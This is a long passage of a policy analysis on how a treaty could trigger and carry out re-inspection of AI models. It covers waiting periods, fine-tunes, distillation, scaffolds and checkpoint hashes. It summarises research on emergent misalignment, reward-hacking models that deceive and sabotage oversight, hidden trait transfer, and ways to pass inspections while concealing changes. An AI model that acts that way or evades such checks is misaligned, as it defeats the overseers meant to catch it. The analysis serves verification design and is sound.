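| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months later (for 60–90 days) | 126 days later |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Häggström, who thinks development should stop altogether, optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. If all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate.

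The estimates also depend on which models have to wait. Lifland assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, which he called generous. A rule limited to models with "significantly greater" capabilities would exempt many of those improvements.

Suppose a developer's best model improves steadily by 14 points a year. With a 90-day wait on every improvement, its researchers would always work with a model about 3.5 points behind the best one. If the wait applied only to models at least 5 points above the last one to complete it, researchers could use each improvement immediately until they reached the 5-point threshold. They would then work for 90 days with a model just below the threshold, catch up fully when the wait ended, and have another 40 days before reaching the next threshold. On average, they would be about 1.2 points behind, roughly a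 third of the gap under the first rule. This calculation ignores the way AI speeds up its own development, but it suggests that the choice of threshold could matter as much as the length of the wait.

The developer could do better still if the rules let it submit smaller updates for inspection while already using them. The latest model to complete the process would never be more than 3.5 points behind the newest, so the 5-point threshold would never apply. Inspectors would see every model, but only after researchers had used it for 90 days. A treaty could prevent this by moving the baseline only when a model had gone unused throughout its inspection.

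If the best score rose by 28 points a year, twice the recent trend, a 5-point gain would take about two months, and a developer would have its next covered model before the previous one had finished a 90-day wait. A treaty with a fixed threshold would then need more inspectors, shorter inspections or a way to examine several models at once. Patel makes the related point that faster progress widens the capability gap between internal and public models, even if the gap in days stays the same.

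The length of the wait matters to inspectors mainly because it determines how much time they have to work. Two weeks might be enough to rerun a fixed set of tests, but annawang expects more capable models to have problems that short tests miss, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together. annawang proposes starting with a 10-day wait and perhaps increasing it to 90 days.

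Delaying the training of the next model would gain less than restricting the use of the present one. Anthropic has put off a pretraining run by six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. He prefers a cap on the share of a company's computation used to make AI more capable. It would apply equally to old and new models, so nobody would have to measure an increase or choose a baseline, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from other uses of the chips. The post by elifland and romeo favours combining the cap, to slow research immediately, with the lag or freeze, for the longer term.

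## Experiments on small fine-tunes and distilled models

A compute trigger excludes small training runs, and a capability trigger excludes changes that don't affect test scores. Both triggers are reasonable only if such changes rarely matter to an inspector. Since 2025, researchers have measured how very small changes to models affect their behaviour and ability, and some of the effects were large.

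### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some about killing people and taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when they trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself, and the model seems to have picked up something about the intent behind it.

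How often the model misbehaved depended heavily on the questions. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers picked afterward because the answers were interesting, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out this difference, repeat the experiment and run broader tests. On the same eight questions, they classed 7.5 per cent of GPT-4o's answers as misaligned after training on insecure code and 0.2 per cent after training on secure code.

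| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Truthfulness | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Completing neutral sentences | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

An inspector who reran only the refusal test, a common safety check, would have found almost nothing. Even among the eight questions, "What is your wish?" separated the two fine-tunes by 32 points, while "I feel bored" separated them by less than 3. If 7.5 per cent of answers are misaligned, a sample of 30 has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one, so the choice of questions matters more to inspectors than the number.

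Schreiber and Goldstein then trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples each, using adapters and only 43 training steps. Two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs, and three more did in one. These two were among the largest models, which suggests that larger models are more susceptible, though Schreiber and Goldstein concede that a few large models could account for the correlation. When they trained the models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned. That result is less surprising because some of the test questions are also about safety and harm.

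In one of these runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 and showed no measurable misalignment, but its behaviour deteriorated sharply soon afterward. Schreiber and Goldstein see this as good news, because a developer can stop early and keep most of the benefit. For treaty inspectors, it means a clean result for one checkpoint may not hold for another saved a few dozen steps later.

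### Which triggers would have fired

DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them for each text fragment. If an example averages 500 fragments, the fine-tune processed 2.7 million fragments and took about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, which is the same size, took nearly seven million times as much compute. Even if the examples were ten times as long as assumed, the fine-tune would fall far short of every compute trigger discussed so far.

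A capability trigger would not have fired either, because it detects gains. The fine-tune trained GPT-4o to write worse code, and all four scores in the table fell. An identity trigger would have detected the change, provided the treaty counted an adapter as part of the weights.

### Smaller doses and quick repairs

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the effect beyond code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, and the matching sets of good advice did not. When they mixed good and bad examples, 25 per cent bad health advice was enough to cause some misalignment, while code required 75 per cent.

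Reinforcement learning produced the same result when the grader rewarded wrong answers, so a developer can cause it without writing any harmful examples. The most realistic of these experiments rewarded a model for cheating on real programming problems. The model deceived people and sabotaged oversight more, but it did not become broadly malicious. Developers do a lot of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and graders with loopholes are common, so this milder result probably deserves more attention from inspectors than the dramatic ones.

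Wang and colleagues could also reverse the misalignment. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1 per cent of the time. A state could exploit this by repairing a model shortly before inspection and repeating the harmful fine-tune afterward. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that much of the apparent speed of such repairs came from differences in the length of the training answers. It also reported that, once the lengths were evened out, models could be misaligned and repaired repeatedly.

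Repairs may also hide a problem without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three methods developers use to prevent misalignment. The methods made misalignment rarer, but certain cues still triggered it, including some in harmless prompts. An inspector who didn't use those cues would pass the model.

### Cheap gains in ability

Small fine-tunes can also raise ability sharply if the skill is narrow. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, taught a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words. Its accuracy rose from 27.3 to 97.6 per cent after two passes through 39,600 examples. Without training, the best prompt they tried reached only 29.8 per cent.

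The model uses about 3 billion weights to process each text fragment, so at 100 fragments per example, the training took roughly 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. At MIRI's estimate of a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, the computation cost about 14 cents. Staff time and idle hardware surely cost far more.

Counting letters is not a skill a treaty needs to cover, and dangerous skills may be much harder to teach. But if a fine-tune raised a model's score on finding one kind of software flaw by 70 points, a capability trigger would fire only if the inspectors' tests included that kind of flaw.

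### What distilled models acquire

Distillation can transfer a much wider range of abilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5 models trained on its answers. AIME and MATH are sets of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights used per fragment | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
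| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Middle student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but much less on the harder tests. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent, and the smallest student's margin over guessing is only about a fifth of the teacher's. Inspectors who relied on an easy test would think the student was nearly as good as its teacher.

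According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion fragments of R1's output are enough for this kind of distillation. Training the largest student on them takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, and generating them with R1 adds about 3 × 10^20. The total is near 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the amount that MIRI's draft would require a state to report, and would cost about $1,000 at MIRI's rate. R1 itself took nearly 4,000 times as much compute. However, distillation drew on what the student had already learned when Alibaba pretrained it on about 18 trillion fragments.

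Epoch AI estimates that a Qwen2.5 model without distillation would have needed several times as much pretraining to match the distilled models on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude more to match them on MATH. Across a broad range of abilities, it thinks distillation reduces the computation a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It also warns that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use.

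*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports equally uneven results from training a Llama model with 3 billion weights on solutions written by commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Llama model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. Its score on MATH rose from 1 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent, but training on plain questions and answers had already achieved 11 per cent. The starting scores are so low that the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form as well as failing to solve the problems, so the gains may overstate how much mathematics it learned.

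### Distillation across borders

The teacher model may belong to another state. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, cites Anthropic's own count of more than 44.8 million exchanges attributed to four Chinese companies by June.

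*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, goes further. It calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and says that it greatly shortened development. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1 appeared. The list may refer to later versions of R1 and V3.

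The advisory also alleges that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. SCSP reports that Kimi K3 scores 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, against 163 for Claude Fable 5. That gap is about four months of progress at the recent rate. But SCSP cautions that nobody can tell from benchmark scores how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own engineering.

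Developers can make this harder. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests new methods have cut the amount of data collected by 90 to 99 per cent. A cut of 90 per cent would still leave a persistent company with a useful amount. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion fragments from Claude, and a tenth of that is more than twice what the R1 students needed.

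The computation used to train a student model is therefore a poor guide to its ability for a re-inspection rule. Laws that don't count the teacher's computation have the same problem. A treaty could instead require a state to declare every model whose outputs it trained on, but a state that had taken outputs from a rival's model without permission would have an obvious reason not to declare it.

### Traits in unrelated data

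Declaring the teacher would matter even if the training data looked harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained a student model on them. The student then tended to choose owls when asked for its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning and found that it worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

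A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose training shifts the teacher's weights from the base model's by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about J·d, where J is the matrix of each output's sensitivity to each weight. If a student starts from the same base and takes one training step toward the teacher's output on squared error, its weights shift by η·Jᵀ·J·d, where η is the step size. The dot product of this shift with d is η·|J·d|², which cannot be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the text is about. A different base model has a different J, so this guarantee no longer holds.

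Dubiński and colleagues transferred traits that would worry an inspector more than a preference for owls. They steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking, then trained students on 100,000 number sequences the teacher had written. The students tried to hack in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the original model and at most 7 per cent for students of teachers that had not been steered to cheat. In another test, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its numbers answered in French for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for others.

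Skills also passed through unrelated data, though less completely. A student trained on ordinary answers from a teacher that could count letters improved at letter counting from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. When Dubiński and colleagues gave similar data to a student built on a different base model, it did not improve. They describe their results as proof that such transfer is possible, and do not show how often it happens in commercial training.

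Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions placed before each conversation. In one case, a student model named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when these instructions matched those used in training and in 13 per cent when the researchers removed them, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. Inspectors should therefore test a model with the instructions its developer uses as well as their own.

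By contrast, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed the effect when training all the weights, and also between different base models. Most of their detailed tests used a model with only 160 million weights. When teacher and student shared a base, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among them. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19 per cent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

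In these results, strong transfer through sampled numbers required a shared base model, but not all transfer did. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next fragment, a method that developers increasingly use. Part of the signal came from the probabilities of the animals' names, so the data was more related to the animals than it looked.

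### Testing whether one model descends from another

Inspectors would want to know whether two models share a base, because a shared base makes hidden transfer more likely. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents tests that compare the weights of two models and calculate how likely the observed similarity would be if the models had been trained independently. A very small probability indicates that one model derives from the other or that both have a common ancestor.

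The tests still detected the link between Llama 2 and Llemma, a model that was trained on another 750 billion fragments of text, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derived from Llama 2.

Inspectors can set the false alarm rate by choosing how small the probability must be. At a cut-off of one in a thousand, a valid test will wrongly link about one in a thousand independent pairs. Comparing 50 models involves 1,225 pairs, so inspectors should expect about one false link and would need a stricter cut-off before accusing anyone. The rate of missed links is harder to estimate because it depends on how much the developer has altered the model and whether it tried to hide the connection.

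These tests need both sets of weights, which states would want to keep secret. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the models' responses. Inspectors give both models many random prompts and check whether the suspected descendant agrees with the supposed parent more often than with unrelated models. They cannot use a fixed threshold, such as 20 per cent agreement, because unrelated models sometimes agree by chance and heavy fine-tuning reduces agreement between related ones.

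Comparing weights would not link a distilled student to its teacher if the student had its own pretrained weights. Comparing responses might, since distillation makes them more alike, but it could not easily distinguish a student from a fine-tune. Inspectors who know the base model and have the altered weights may be able to learn more. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified hidden traits from the change in a student's weights, without the data that caused the change.

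### Ordinary fine-tunes

These experiments differ from most fine-tunes because researchers chose uniformly bad data, or teachers with a strong and deliberate quirk, to produce an effect they could measure. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably make a model misaligned, while artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. In Schreiber and Goldstein's control, GPT-4o scored about the same on three of the four tests after training on secure code, and higher on the fourth, truthfulness.

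Inspectors would have to find the few fine-tunes that matter among many that don't. Suppose a state's developers make 1,000 fine-tunes a year, of which five matter, and a quick test of disposition catches 90 per cent of those five but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 54 fine-tunes, only four or five of them correctly. Inspectors could examine 54 models more closely, but not 1,000, so the test would be useful as long as they ran a second test on flagged models before making any accusation.

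## Scaffolding and longer running time: new abilities from unchanged weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which inspectors can compare with an earlier version. A developer can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, by improving its scaffold or letting it run for longer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as prompting, tool use and low-compute fine-tuning, and found that most improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

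At that time, models lost track of long tasks, so extra running time soon stopped helping. This changed around November 2025, at least for hacking, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models.

### How the same weights can do more

A language model turns text into more text, and it can take in only a limited amount at once. The scaffold controls what goes in and what happens to the output. If the model writes a command, the scaffold can run it and add the result to the next input, which is how a model uses a tool. When a task involves more text than the model can take in at once, the scaffold can have the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary, a method called compaction. It can also run several copies of the model together, with one planning, another acting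 and a third checking the results.

Developers measure running time in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. More tokens let the model explore and correct its mistakes in one long attempt, or make many short attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 5 per cent chance per attempt and 50 attempts, the probability is 92 per cent. Someone still has to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy in hacking, where a break-in either works or doesn't, but much harder when checking an answer requires a laboratory experiment.

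### One model in different scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acted, saw the result and acted again. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a full plan before carrying it out. Each model had three attempts at each question with each scaffold.

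On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent with the simple loop and 84 per cent with the team of three, excluding runs that a software fault spoiled. Counting those runs as wrong narrows the gap from 28 points to 14. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart. The simple loop also had a different browsing tool and no text editor, so the structure may not explain the whole gap. This hardly matters for a treaty, because tools are also part of the scaffold.

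On the harder questions, the most accurate combination was also the cheapest. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first scaffold reached 86 per cent accuracy at 23 cents per correct answer, compared with $1.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 run as a team.

Memory made an even bigger difference in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which tested the model on unfamiliar turn-based games. With the standard scaffold, the model kept only the notes it chose to write. The other scaffold used features OpenAI had designed for the model, which preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations.

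| Reasoning effort | Score with standard scaffold | Score with OpenAI's memory features | Approximate cost with standard scaffold | Approximate cost with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum effort, the second scaffold added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. At low effort, it added 80 points. An inspector who had used only the standard scaffold at low effort would have reported that the model failed at games it could nearly always win. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, so memory may help less in work that lacks them.

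Elaborate scaffolds do not always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding tools with METR's own, more general scaffolds. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7 per cent of resamples of the data, or about half. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5 per cent. Giving Opus 32 million tokens instead of 8 million in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. One likely reason the tools showed no advantage is that people normally use them interactively and check the work as it proceeds, while METR's tests run without human help.

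Scaffolds might also matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is only 73.2 to 77.6 per cent. But the second range covers just three scaffolds, and scores near the top of a test have less room to improve. On Starace's harder questions, the strongest Claude model gained the most from a better scaffold, so negotiators should not assume that scaffolds will stop mattering.

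### One model with more tokens

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) varied the amount of computation instead. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they ran six models on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold, using compaction and letting the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. They compared results at testers' usual token limits with results at much higher limits.

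| Benchmark | Usual limit | Higher limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. In half of the attempts, the models were told whether each answer was right, which a user would not always know. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

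Hacking ability rose much more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a stricter time horizon than METR's. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

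These tests are inexpensive. In AISI's earlier experiments, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million, so an inspector who kept to the lower limit to save a few dollars per run would have missed them.

### Why existing triggers fail

Identity and compute triggers miss all of these gains, and MIRI's draft treaty deliberately excludes prompting. A capability trigger would fire only if someone retested the model, and a state that had not changed the weights would see no reason to request a retest.

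Longer running time also weakens limits on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that a developer can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by running the model with about 25 times as many tokens. In the example behind this estimate, however, the token count rises from 111,300 to 1.6 million, which is only about 14 times as many. At either ratio, a model trained just below MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25 on some tasks. Ruiloba Portilla still considers the limits useful because the gains diminish as tokens increase and models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

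At the other extreme, a treaty could require re-inspection after every software change. If a state's developers ran 20 products on inspected models and updated each one weekly, inspectors would receive 1,040 notices a year. Most, but not all, of the changes would be trivial. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found three submissions to a SWE-bench leaderboard that used the same scaffold and the same Claude model on different dates. They solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems, so inspectors would have learned no more from the scaffold's name than they do from a model's version number.

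### Declaring the whole system

A treaty could require states to declare the system as well as the model. The declaration would list the hash of the weights, the tools, the kind of memory, the number of copies that work together and the maximum number of tokens per task. Any change to these entries would require notice, and a large change, such as a tenfold increase in tokens or access to a new kind of tool, would also require a new test. Developers could fix bugs and reword instructions without giving notice.

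The file would also need to include the settings used to run the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that the same open models scored differently depending on which company hosted them, partly because some hosts cut answers short. A state could exploit this by giving inspectors a version with a low limit on answer length.

Declarations would reveal some of the state's secrets, since a good scaffold is valuable and a list of its parts would help a rival copy it. They would also be only a rough guide to ability. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* found that complex scaffolds were not reliably better than simple ones, so a change that looked minor on the form could affect ability more than a new tool would.

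Inspectors would then have to check that the declared system is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure hardware that runs only software both states have approved, which could show that the deployed model is the one that was tested. They warn that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. Declarations would also miss scaffolds built by other people. A company that sells access to a model does not know everything its customers connect to it, and if it publishes the weights, it has no way to find out everything that users connect to the model.

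### Testing with the strongest scaffold and a margin

Inspectors could instead try to find the most a model can do. They would need the developer's own scaffold, because models may be trained to work with it. *AgencyBench* (2026) compared scaffolds on ten scenarios and found that Claude Opus 4.5 performed 20.5 per cent better in its developer's software than in a general scaffold. But a state that wanted a low score would hand over an old version of the scaffold, so inspectors should also bring their own.

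Using several scaffolds would also make comparisons with the baseline more reliable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agreed on which models were best. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, they scored 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another. Inspectors who used a single scaffold could conclude that an update was weaker than its predecessor when most other scaffolds would show the opposite.

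A safety margin would account for scaffolds better than the ones inspectors have. Suppose a treaty restricts any model with a hacking time horizon of eight hours or more. If inspectors test with 2.5 million tokens, and a larger budget can multiply the horizon by seven, they would have to restrict models with a measured horizon of about 70 minutes. If they test with 50 million tokens, they measure that gain directly and can use a smaller margin, such as a twofold margin, which would lower the threshold to four hours. Paying for more tokens therefore helps inspectors avoid restricting harmless models.

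Five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550 at $10 a run, or $10,650 using each of three scaffolds. Prices vary widely between models. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI paid about $85 for a network-attack test of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Very long tasks are harder to fit into an inspection. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, models rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one in 14 hours for $251, a job Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. A single run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and took 19 days, which is longer than Anthropic's 14-day waiting period.

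Nobody knows how large the margin should be. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off, but did not study picking the best of repeated attempts. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a post by METR researchers, joelbkr describes a set of AI research tasks on which scores kept rising with more attempts, although the researchers had expected them to flatten. They say the limits are unclear. A sensible rule would be to raise the budget until scores stop rising, as AISI is trying to do, and to require a wider margin where they are still rising. The declaring state would object to the wider margin because its models would be restricted for abilities that nobody had yet demonstrated.

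### Testing again on a schedule

Scaffolds keep improving after an inspection, so inspectors could keep a working copy of each model and retest it every six months with the best scaffolds then available. A treaty that copied the EU code's exemption for unchanged models would cancel these retests, which could reveal gains from new scaffolds.

Testing ten models twice a year with three scaffolds would cost about $213,000 in computation at the price above. Staff and a data centre that both states trusted would cost far more. The list of models would grow with every inspection unless the treaty let inspectors drop old models that even a good scaffold could not make dangerous.

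Testing for disposition could perhaps be less frequent. Starace cites a study of six advanced models by Gringras (2026), which found that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. But new permissions can still give an existing tendency new effects, so they should prompt a test before the next round.

With a six-month schedule, an improvement that appeared at a random time would go untested for three months on average. The treaty could shorten this delay by requiring an early round of tests whenever a published scaffold raised scores sharply. But a state could finish a secret scaffold the day after an inspection and use it only in its own laboratories, so inspectors would not find it in a declaration or have it for their next tests.

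Watching the chips would not reveal much either. If a data centre processes a trillion tokens a day, a hacking attempt that uses 50 million tokens is 0.005 per cent of its work. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights inside a closely monitored data centre, but they say it is difficult to monitor every use of a model because inspectors would have to know about every running copy. Of the three remedies, only the margin works without the state's cooperation after the inspection, and it covers gains only up to its own size. A twofold margin would not be enough if a secret scaffold tripled a model's time horizon.

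## Registering every checkpoint when weights change daily

Compute and capability triggers both require someone to measure how much a model has changed. An identity trigger applies to any difference from the weights on file, so it needs no such measurement and would catch the tiny fine-tunes that the other two miss. Its main drawback is the number of reports it would produce, because some developers now change their weights several times a day.

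### Filing a hash and waiting

The waiting-period proposal that annawang published on 11 November 2026 uses an identity trigger. A developer would have to send an auditor the hash of each checkpoint and, for a set number of days afterward, could use that checkpoint only for safety tests.

The developer, not the auditor, would run the tests, which would last 10 days at first and possibly 90 later. Training could continue from the same weights during the tests, since the proposal does not count this as internal use. If a checkpoint from any stage of training is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, its whole family comes under the rule.

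In an emergency, the auditor can make an exception and release a single checkpoint early if a harmful model is already causing damage and a developer has just trained a patched model that could counter it. The exception applies only to that incident, and a standards body or legislature then confirms or revokes the decision.

annawang also lists alternatives. The wait could start from the first checkpoint, from the final one, or from any checkpoint similar enough to the one the developer eventually deploys. The last option would need far fewer waits, but someone would have to decide what counts as similar, which is the judgement an identity trigger is supposed to avoid.

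### What would change between rival states

The proposal is for one country. It depends on three things that two rival states would not have: a legislature that sets the waiting period, an auditor everyone trusts, and penalties for developers who wrongly claim an exemption.

The auditor would be the easiest to replace. Nobody can work back from a hash to the weights, so the declaring state could send its hashes straight to the inspecting state. The inspecting state would learn how often the declaring state saved checkpoints, and could use the hashes to confirm that any weights it had stolen were genuine. These seem like small losses. Testing is harder, because the inspecting state would not accept the developer's own results and would want to run its own tests on the weights.

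The emergency exception would cause more trouble. If the other state had to approve early use, it could block a defence against its own attack. But if each state could declare its own emergencies, either could skip the wait whenever it liked. A workable version might let a state act first, under a permission that expires after a few days, but require it to name the incident in advance and show inspectors the records of what the model did afterward.

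The register would also have to work if a state acts in bad faith. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that a state's declared models and their outputs were produced as it claims, confirming that those models have the required properties, accounting for all the computing in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. A hash helps with the first two because it ties a claim or a test result to one particular file. It does not help with the other two. If a state never files a hash for its best model, nothing in the register will show that one is missing.

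The tools for those other tasks are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert. A register set up today would depend heavily on the declaring state's honesty.

### What a hash proves

SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Flipping a single bit in the file flips about half of the hash's bits, in a pattern nobody can predict, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash. If a file's hash matches that of a file the state registered in March, the two files are identical.

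A state also can't start the wait for a model it is still training, because it can't compute a hash for weights that don't exist yet. But registering a hash takes almost no effort, so a developer could register thousands of checkpoints, let all the waits run at once, and choose its favourite on the tenth day. Inspectors would not have known which one to test, so a treaty should require the state to name its candidates early or limit how many checkpoints can wait at a time.

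A hash does not show how much a model has changed. Suppose a developer makes three altered copies of an inspected model. It saves the same weights in a different order in the first, rounds them to fewer digits in the second, and fine-tunes the third on insecure code, as in the emergent-misalignment experiments. All three hashes look equally unrelated to the original's, although only the third model has learned to give malicious answers.

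A treaty could remove some of these false alarms. A standard file format would prevent the one caused by the reordered copy. For the rounded copy, the state could register its rounding program, and inspectors could run it on the original weights and check that the result had the declared hash. Software developers already do something similar with "reproducible builds", which let outsiders confirm that a program came from the published code.

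Audrey Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, wants AI developers to include a hash in the name of every version in use, because the "Model 4.5" people use today may not be the one they use tomorrow. The developer would also record the complete test run on secure hardware and deposit a copy of the model for release on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models had overtaken it on every tracked risk. Rival states might accept delayed release because old weights are less worth protecting. The release would come too late to prevent harm, but a government that lied about a model would know that the other side would eventually find out.

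Even if a file on disk matches the registered copy, the chips may be running a different model. Tang would address this with deterministic inference, software settings that make the same weights and input always produce the same output. Normally, small rounding differences can change an answer. Inspectors could then rerun logged requests on the registered copy and compare the results. If an unregistered model had answered 1 per cent of the logged requests, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those requests. The check fails if the state leaves those requests out of the log.

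### New weights every few hours

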